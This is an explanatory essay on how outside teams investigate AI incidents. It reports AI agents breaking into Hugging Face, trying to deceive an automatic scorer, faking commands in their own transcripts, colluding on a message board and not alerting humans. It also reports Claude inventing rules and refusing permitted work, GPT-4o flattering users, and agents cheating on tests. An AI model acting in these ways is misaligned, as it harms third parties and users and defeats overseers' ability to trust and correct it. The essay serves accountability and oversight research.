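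The outside team also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any task by then, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI did report attempts to deceive the scorer, so the two accounts overlap. But a company that accepted only its own explanation might secure the answers and leave the scorer exposed. If OpenAI had investigated alone, its account would probably have become the standard one.

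### When customers complain

Product failures usually receive much less scrutiny than this. The company explains the cause in a blog post or a few messages on social media, and often no second inquiry follows.

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, users complained that it praised almost anything, including bad business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On May 2 it said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good.

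Outsiders could reproduce the flattery only until OpenAI withdrew the update, and they never had access to the training signals. OpenAI's explanation is still fairly believable, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overrules its own testers.

Starting in August 2025, developers complained that Claude was producing worse code, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling it to cope with demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic found three separate faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic's internal checks had missed these faults, and it needed many user reports to identify them. The company said in its own account that privacy rules had limited its engineers' access to conversations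 that users had not reported. A developer's "full access" can therefore be narrower for a product in public use than for a test.

The users were right that quality had dropped, but they could not confirm that Anthropic had never reduced it on purpose. That would have required access to the server settings and the staff messages about them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had to explain its chatbot Grok several times. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Users suspected that someone at the company had told it to. xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, and it started publishing those instructions. It did not name the employee or publish the internal record of the change. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model,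 which it said had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts. It quoted the instructions it held responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

Outsiders could see in xAI's published instructions that the company had recently added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted the line as the scandal broke. This is more than OpenAI offered for its Hugging Face agents. But outsiders still had to trust that xAI was running the instructions it published, and they could not test its assurance that the underlying model was not to blame.

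In January 2026, people complained that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Musk replied that Grok only produced what users asked for, that hostile prompts might occasionally cause something unexpected, and that he knew of no naked images of minors. The company restricted the feature in stages. Because Grok had posted many of the pictures publicly on X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, could estimate from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Outsiders could measure the harm better than in any of the other product cases, but they could not find out what tests xAI had run before launching the feature or who had approved it.

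In the most recent dispute, in November 2026, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). The Russian-language article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives the reply of company spokesman Edwin Arbus, who attributed the unfinished tasks to excessive caution. He said that during long jobs Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is able and allowed to do. He said Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5.

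That last point is useful because customers can try Opus 5.5 themselves. Anthropic also confirmed a fault in its own tests. Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of moderately difficult sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

The suspicion had some basis, however. Arbus acknowledged that Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models for the first two days after its launch in June, and called this a mistake. The company estimated that the limits had affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it dropped them on June 10.

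Arbus asked users with unfinished tasks to send their session identifiers so that Anthropic could look for the cause. This should help with ordinary bugs, but people who suspect sabotage would have to rely on the company they suspect. Anthropic would have a better chance of convincing them if it let an outside team rerun a sample of those sessions on models with and without the disputed training.

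## Agreeing the terms on which outsiders take part

An outside team could settle a dispute like that one only if Anthropic gave it the right records and let it ask the right questions. In a joint inquiry, the two sides negotiate both before the work starts, often while the company is still dealing with the incident. The terms limit what the inquiry can find, however good the investigators are.

OpenAI settled its terms with METR and Redwood on July 29, 2026, one day after METR published its view of what a thorough outside inquiry requires. This makes it fairly easy to compare what METR wanted with what it accepted.

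### What METR proposed

According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to systematically log incidents like the Hugging Face attack and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. METR had reason to expect more incidents, because in May it had documented 44 cases of agents at major AI companies deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

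Besides the basic facts of an incident, METR wanted investigators to establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly. To answer these questions, it asked to rerun the models and to search the training data using a model prompted to flag every example of a behaviour such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox. It also asked for interviews with staff and for complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct events.

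METR suggested ablation for the most thorough inquiries. This means removing part of the training data, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour changes. Ablation probably comes closest to proving a root cause, but it is slow and expensive, and outsiders would need the developer's computers to do it.

| Term | METR's proposal, July 28 | OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July 29 | Anthropic with METR, September |
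|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | What the agents did, and what in training and deployment caused it | Seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour | The four incidents; no list of questions in Anthropic's summary |
| Dates | Long enough to include similar events in training | June 26 to July 13 | May go beyond the dates of the incidents |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | Transcripts, including some unconnected with the incidents |
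| Models | Run every model involved | No access to the main model | Not stated |
| Training data | Search for similar behaviour | Out of scope | Not stated |
| Staff | Interviews | Interviews with nine researchers | Interviews; staff may share confidential information |
| Time | Weeks or months | Two days on site, later six | Eight weeks, extendable |

### Scope and dates

Wijk and colleagues agreed to find out which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. METR had proposed similar versions of all these questions. OpenAI added the question of whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

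OpenAI's question was worth asking because an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs cannot be broken into by the required method, which gave agents an incentive to cheat. But it was also the only question on the list whose answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

The agreement left out METR's questions about whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's handling of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

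These exclusions stopped the team from following up promising leads. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them took orders from strangers on a message board. The team could not investigate this, or whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's commercial products, for example by generating training data for other models. The effect on commercial products would presumably matter to OpenAI's customers.

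The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only that shorter period. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The inquiry therefore missed both the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later stages of their attack on OpenAI's own systems.

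The end date makes sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, which shut the agents out on July 13. But it weakened the team's answer to whether any agent had rewritten the earlier part of its transcript, a question that was in scope. The team saw no agent succeed by July 13, but agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems in the following week, and the team could not rule out that some succeeded then. An agreement could avoid this problem by letting investigators pursue an agreed question past the end date.

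### Records, models and staff

Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask OpenAI's staff to export data, so the company controlled access to its own evidence. The team's early sets of transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. But the transcripts included the agents' unedited chains of thought, without which the team could have said very little about the agents' motives.

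The lack of access to the research model was a more serious handicap. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Nearly all the attacking agents had run on this model, so the team could read what they had done but could not rerun them under different conditions. For example, it could not take an agent at the moment it received stolen Hugging Face credentials, add a clear instruction to leave other companies alone, and see whether it carried on. Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on its own models, and the results helped overturn its first diagnosis.

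Locking away a model that has just helped to break into another company is prudent, but OpenAI's own engineers could have run it for the investigators on isolated machines. This would have been much less risky than the test that led to the attack.

The team spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who described their impressions of the agents' behaviour and explained how OpenAI had assembled the data. Wijk and colleagues found them forthcoming. But the investigation's scope gave the team no reason to question the on-call staff who had let the test continue in June, or their managers. An agreement should specify which kinds of employees the investigators can interview and what those employees may disclose. Anthropic has agreed that its staff can share confidential information with METR. Without such permission, engineers have to guess which answers might get them into trouble.

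### Time and money

OpenAI at first offered the team two days. The team worked at OpenAI's offices from the evening of July 29 to July 31 and submitted a draft the next day, warning that it could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited the team back on August 5 and 6, and again on August 15 and 16.

The extra days changed the findings. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the team discovered only on its second-to-last day how far the agents had gone to manipulate their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples the team found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators would have missed them if OpenAI had kept to the original two days.

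Six days was still very little time for three people. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The team caught the agents making mistakes and interpreting the behaviour in the transcripts too charitably. It saw no sign that they were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. With more time, people could have read more of the important passages themselves.

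As usual, METR took no fee, but the team accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and that AI companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering.

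METR could probably have paid for the tokens itself. It announced on August 14 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. Paying would have removed one reason for outsiders to doubt the result, but the team would still have depended on OpenAI. Sol's safeguards against hacking initially hindered the analysis, and only OpenAI could switch them off.

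### Comment, redaction and publication

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Read literally, this clause allowed OpenAI to remove almost every finding in the report.

In practice the developer removed much less. It let the team publish thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The developer also removed some figures, details of how the agents' machines reset themselves, and context about how it had trained and used the research model. It gave intellectual property as the reason. The missing context about training is probably the greatest loss, because it could be relevant to the root cause.

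The main protection for readers was the team's statement on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the team's conclusions, except where the text said otherwise. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the team could have used the statement to warn readers. This gave OpenAI a good reason to redact with restraint. But the statement covers only information that mattered to the team's answers to seven questions, so OpenAI could have removed a passage of great interest to a regulator without making the statement false.

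OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the team made changes in response, but readers cannot tell which sentences changed. METR (2026) was more transparent about its revisions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic updated that report during the review, and METR published two versions of its review with an appendix on the differences between them. A similar list of the changes OpenAI requested would let readers judge whether the team had softened anything.

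The Opus 4.6 review also used a different method of redaction. Anthropic wrote the risk report and decided what to remove from the public version, while METR read the full text and gave its opinion of the cuts. METR had used this method before, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, and judged those redactions justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). The method's weakness is that the company still writes the main report.

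Redaction became contentious again in November 2026. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* distinguishes this study from METR's inquiry into the break-ins. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and said the public one understated the acceleration. But according to KSL, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

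Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument about research speed, but it is weaker for an incident report, because a description of how a safeguard failed seldom helps a competitor build a better model. An incident report might still contain an unfixed security flaw or a victim's data. An agreement could list these as grounds for redaction and require the company to state which one applies to each cut. A regulator could receive the full text.

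The outside team published its 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. OpenAI had been reading the team's drafts since the start of the month and sent its final redactions two days before publication. The team did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and the scope of its work did not allow it to confirm what OpenAI wrote. Only OpenAI could therefore prepare a response to any disagreement. If both sides had exchanged drafts, they might at least have explained why they disagreed about the agents' motive.

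### What the outsiders added

The team's explanation of that motive starts with how ExploitGym works. As in Anthropic's exercises, an agent has to retrieve a hidden "flag". Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended method.

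OpenAI had not switched on any check of the kind the agents expected, and an agent could have got full marks just by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive a scorer they had misunderstood, and broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The numbers behind this finding are less certain than the finding itself. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The main motive was to understand the scorer or obtain its code for about 60 agents, and to find solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. But 89 of the 100 showed at least some interest in solutions or transcripts, and the team did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully. Better evidence for the finding is that agents were looking for information about the scorer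 after they already had a way to produce the answers.

The team also described how agents that were supposed to be isolated had organised themselves. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It told others to find agents that were running out of computing budget and persuade them to end their own runs, so that the group could see how the scorer reacted. Several agreed, and they often mentioned helping their "peers" in their chains of thought.

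Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The team found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did, so a developer should not count on its agents to report one another.

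Cotra admits she began the inquiry with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately to steal answer keys, perhaps leaving each other occasional notes. Some of the corrections also came from OpenAI, which revealed a number of key details at a security conference a week after the inquiry began. But Cotra is a specialist, and she still misunderstood the attack after reading OpenAI's first statement, so the statement had evidently left out a great deal.

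### How independent was it?

Many readers objected to the terms when the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody was investigating how agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. This commenter praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry after imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, through legislation if companies would not grant it.

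Others pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its data proved inadequate. A moderator of the site thought the report was much better than having only the company's version. Some suspected that OpenAI had withheld the research model to protect trade secrets, a more ordinary motive than hiding the truth about the attack, though it would leave the public just as uninformed.

Commenters also asked whether the team could have used another company's model to read the transcripts. Using Claude would have been awkward because OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its unredacted records. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would have been easier to accept because OpenAI could have hosted it on its own machines. Future agreements should allow the use of an open-weight model, at least when the developer's own models are under investigation.

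The investigators defended the arrangement. They valued being brought in early, while OpenAI's own inquiry was still going on. In a summary for Redwood, Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They also worried that a hostile report would discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. They acknowledged that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

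The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the choice of questions to a degree that would be hard to defend in an air crash inquiry. They are less convincing about the answers, because a company with complete control over its investigators would have prevented two of their statements. The report contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the attack on the day OpenAI published it. Within days Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, said that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

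The precedent could also do harm, because a less willing company could now offer two days and a short list of questions and point out that METR once accepted the same. METR could help prevent this by publishing minimum terms and declining to call an inquiry independent when a company refuses them.

Companies have legitimate security concerns. METR disclosed on August 31 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information. A developer might still reasonably hesitate to let such an organisation take transcripts away. But the OpenAI team did most of its analysis on OpenAI's premises, which already deals with much of this risk. Because developers can control where investigators read the evidence, security is a poor reason to limit what they may ask about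 it.

### The Anthropic agreement

The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* (September 9) describes an agreement between Anthropic and METR that avoids some of these problems. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could check whether the models behaved recklessly at other times. It also has eight weeks initially, far longer than OpenAI's six days. Either side could refuse an extension, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

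METR also has much less to read. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each by a single agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A small team should be able to read all seven closely and use AI mainly to search the wider set of transcripts.

In its summary of the agreement, Anthropic did not mention whether METR could run the models or search the training data. Running the models should be straightforward, because Anthropic's staff have already rerun the three that they studied in depth. Access to the training data would be especially valuable. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward the behaviour. METR could test that conclusion only with the same data.

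The summary also omits who makes the final decision on redactions and when METR will publish. As of November 5, METR's list of publications contained no report on the four incidents. Eight weeks from the announcement was November 4, so the parties may have extended the inquiry, or METR may have been writing up its findings. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and an agreed publication date would have protected both organisations from the suspicion that they had timed the report to suit the share sale.

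### Evaluators already inside the company

Some of these negotiations would be unnecessary if outsiders were already inside the company when something went wrong. Anthropic has promised to host embedded evaluators, who work for another organisation but are based at the company, as part of its commitment to slow the development of frontier AI. McCandlish presented METR's study of Anthropic's research as an example of why embedded evaluators are a good idea, since reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

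Some outsiders have already had shorter stays at developers. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, in work published in March 2026. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood employee. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. However, they were testing defences rather than investigating an incident.

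An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have asked about the message board in June, if they had permission to read security alerts. They could have asked OpenAI to copy evidence before it rebuilt the compromised machines. They would also have known how the company stored its transcripts, which the METR and Redwood team spent part of its six days finding out.

Permanent access can make evaluators less independent. An evaluator who sees the company's staff every day may become reluctant to embarrass them. The evaluator might also have reviewed the safeguard that later failed, and would then be investigating their own work. It would be sensible for embedded evaluators to raise the alarm and secure the evidence, then hand the inquiry to people who had no part in the earlier decisions.

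Outside evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings. METR described its access to Anthropic's internal data in the November study as "unprecedented", but it still could not tell the public everything it had concluded. Before evaluators arrive, Anthropic should therefore agree with them what they may disclose without its consent and whom they may contact if they think it is concealing a serious incident.

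## Whether dependence changes what investigators report

Critics of joint inquiries often assume that an investigator who needs a developer's goodwill will be lenient with it. The developer may pay the investigator, choose the investigator, or decide whether to give the same people access next time. The two sides may also share friends and former colleagues. These ties may have different effects, and the best evidence about them comes from outside AI.

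### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

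Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

In the new system the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900 at the time). Plants under the old system reported paying around 24,000 rupees. A full audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors had probably not been taking all the measurements. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay depended on accuracy, with the most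 accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges re-checked plants under both systems. Under the old system, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably because these attract less attention than very low ones. The pattern was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney.

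| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors apparently still invented some narrow passes. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it did not come from honest firms joining the new one. The same firms in Gujarat behaved differently when the terms changed, whereas arguments about AI evaluators tend to focus on whether particular people have integrity.

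About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The plants had reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

Nobody can tell which change made the audit reports more accurate, because the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks together. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks do little if a plant can still choose an auditor known for leniency, and an auditor who faces no re-checks can take a higher fee and report as before. An AI company therefore cannot cite the Gujarat experiment as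 proof that an outside team is independent just because the team doesn't charge the company.

### Sponsored medical research

Medicine has much more evidence, but none of it comes from an experiment like Gujarat's. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

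The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. For harms, they had only four papers, and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to support a conclusion. Companies may also prefer to sponsor trials of products they expect to succeed, which would produce some of the gap without any bias. The review's "sponsored" category includes studies that companies ran themselves, so it combines the equivalents of developer-run and joint inquiries.

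Two of the smaller findings are more useful for AI. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment), so those checks did not detect whatever favoured the sponsors. The cause may be the choice of question, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. OpenAI had a similar opportunity through its control over scope. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Readers of a joint inquiry should therefore pay more attention to its data than to its summary, especially where the developer has commented on emphasis and tone.

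### Money

METR avoids the most obvious part of the Gujarat problem by charging no fee. It says it also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be less strict. METR's founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an older post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that it accepted some donations from lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, and that these made up less than half of its funding.

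METR also has much more money than it used to. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But money can't get it access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

Donors can have preferences too. Some of METR's funders are connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the dangers of AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked evaluators over such ties. Dependence on these donors could push a report against the developer's interests, since a donor who fears a catastrophe may be more interested in alarming results.

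*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and personnel links between the AI industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in the company under investigation would have a reason to want a mild report. Philanthropists worried about AI might prefer a harsher one, but the two influences would not necessarily cancel out. Evaluators could address much of this objection by publishing their main donors' AI holdings.

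Some developers pay their outside evaluators. Anthropic is paying directly for staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Anthropic said it was doing this because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would resemble Gujarat's. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) illustrate the risk of evaluators being paid directly by the companies they assess with the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

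### The invitation

METR's donors do not decide which incidents it investigates. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to invite METR, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it by name for permanent outside oversight. A Gujarati auditor could win customers by being known as lenient, but METR has less need to do that because it has few rivals and more work than it can handle.

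The shortage is mainly of people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes said METR struggled to hire enough researchers even when it had the money. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Testing can also be expensive. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that to test responsibly whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

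A lottery like Gujarat's would work badly because so few teams are qualified. It might select a team with nobody free, or one that had approved the safeguard that failed. But someone other than the developer, such as the managers of a pooled fund, could still choose the team, much as an air crash board picks its own investigators.

Licensing evaluators would probably not be enough. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for "independent verification organisations" and the other a state register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom devised the framework's model, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". That is a good reason for oversight, but Gujarat's auditors held government certificates while falsifying 29% of their readings. A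 licensed evaluator would face much the same temptation if the company could choose, pay and replace it.

### Access next time

The most direct evidence that dependence on future access changes a report comes from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The report acknowledged that METR's need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

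METR described leaving out weak claims only when they were unflattering, whereas ordinary good editing would leave out weak flattering claims too. A more serious concession was that any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Readers cannot tell from the published text, however carefully it was written, whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its results.

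One reader commented beneath the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was fair in the spring. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that by late September, executives of six large technology companies had signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. After such a public promise, a company would be embarrassed to fall out with the best-known evaluator. But the pledge is voluntary, and a company could keep it by hiring someone more accommodating.

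METR has nevertheless published many findings unfavorable to its hosts. The Frontier Risk Report, which the participating companies could not veto, concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information. It contradicted OpenAI about the motive for the Hugging Face attack and said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

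METR has also kept its access after reporting unwelcome findings. After describing weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it published four more assessments of Anthropic's models or risk reports by early November, according to METR's own list. This record is hard to reconcile with Anthropic having totally captured METR, but it does not show what METR would have written if it had never needed further access. METR's own admissions suggest that dependence affects omissions, redactions and the design of the exercise more than it affects the main findings.

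Other evaluators have less money and may feel the pressure more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not settle it. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, even an entirely independent investigator could learn less, because the remaining staff depend on the company for their jobs.

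### Careers and friends

Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she founded METR. She has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest. When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, but she says more recent legal advice suggests it is unlikely to be enforceable. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two more recent arrivals at METR, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind.

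Former employees are useful to an inquiry because they know how a lab trains its models and where it keeps its records, but they may find it hard to criticize former colleagues. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment does not refute this, because random assignment would have ended many old relationships as well as changing the incentives.

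The prospect of a future job at a developer may influence an evaluator more than a past job there. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the developer, and others may not know about that hope. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting, and that the standard is lenient about family and friends. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments.

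People who recently worked for the developer under investigation, or who still hold its shares, should probably not help write the findings, though they could explain its systems to those who do. Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and banning all former lab staff would exclude many of the few people able to do the work. Investigators should also agree not to take a job with the developer for a year or two after the inquiry.

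### Being trusted and being right

An investigator can remove all these ties and still fail to persuade people. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, is among METR's critics, according to Infobae. Someone who distrusts effective altruism might prefer a report from Accenture to one from METR, even if the developer had paid Accenture and its consultants knew less about how agents behave, but that preference would be little evidence of which report was correct.

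Trust still affects what a report can achieve. Gujarat's regulator trusted the old audits so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality, so an honest auditor's findings would probably have gone unread too. The researchers could identify the false readings because someone repeated the measurements.

An AI inquiry could similarly have a second team, chosen by someone other than the developer or the first team, analyse a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the first team's answers. In the OpenAI case, a second team could have re-examined 20 of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify. A disagreement would show how much the finding depended on the people or model reading the transcripts, but not which team was right, because no instrument measures a motive the way a probe measures soot. The second team would still need the developer's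 permission to see the transcripts, which is a good reason to write the re-check into the agreement before anyone knows what the first team will find.

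## Checking that the records are complete and true

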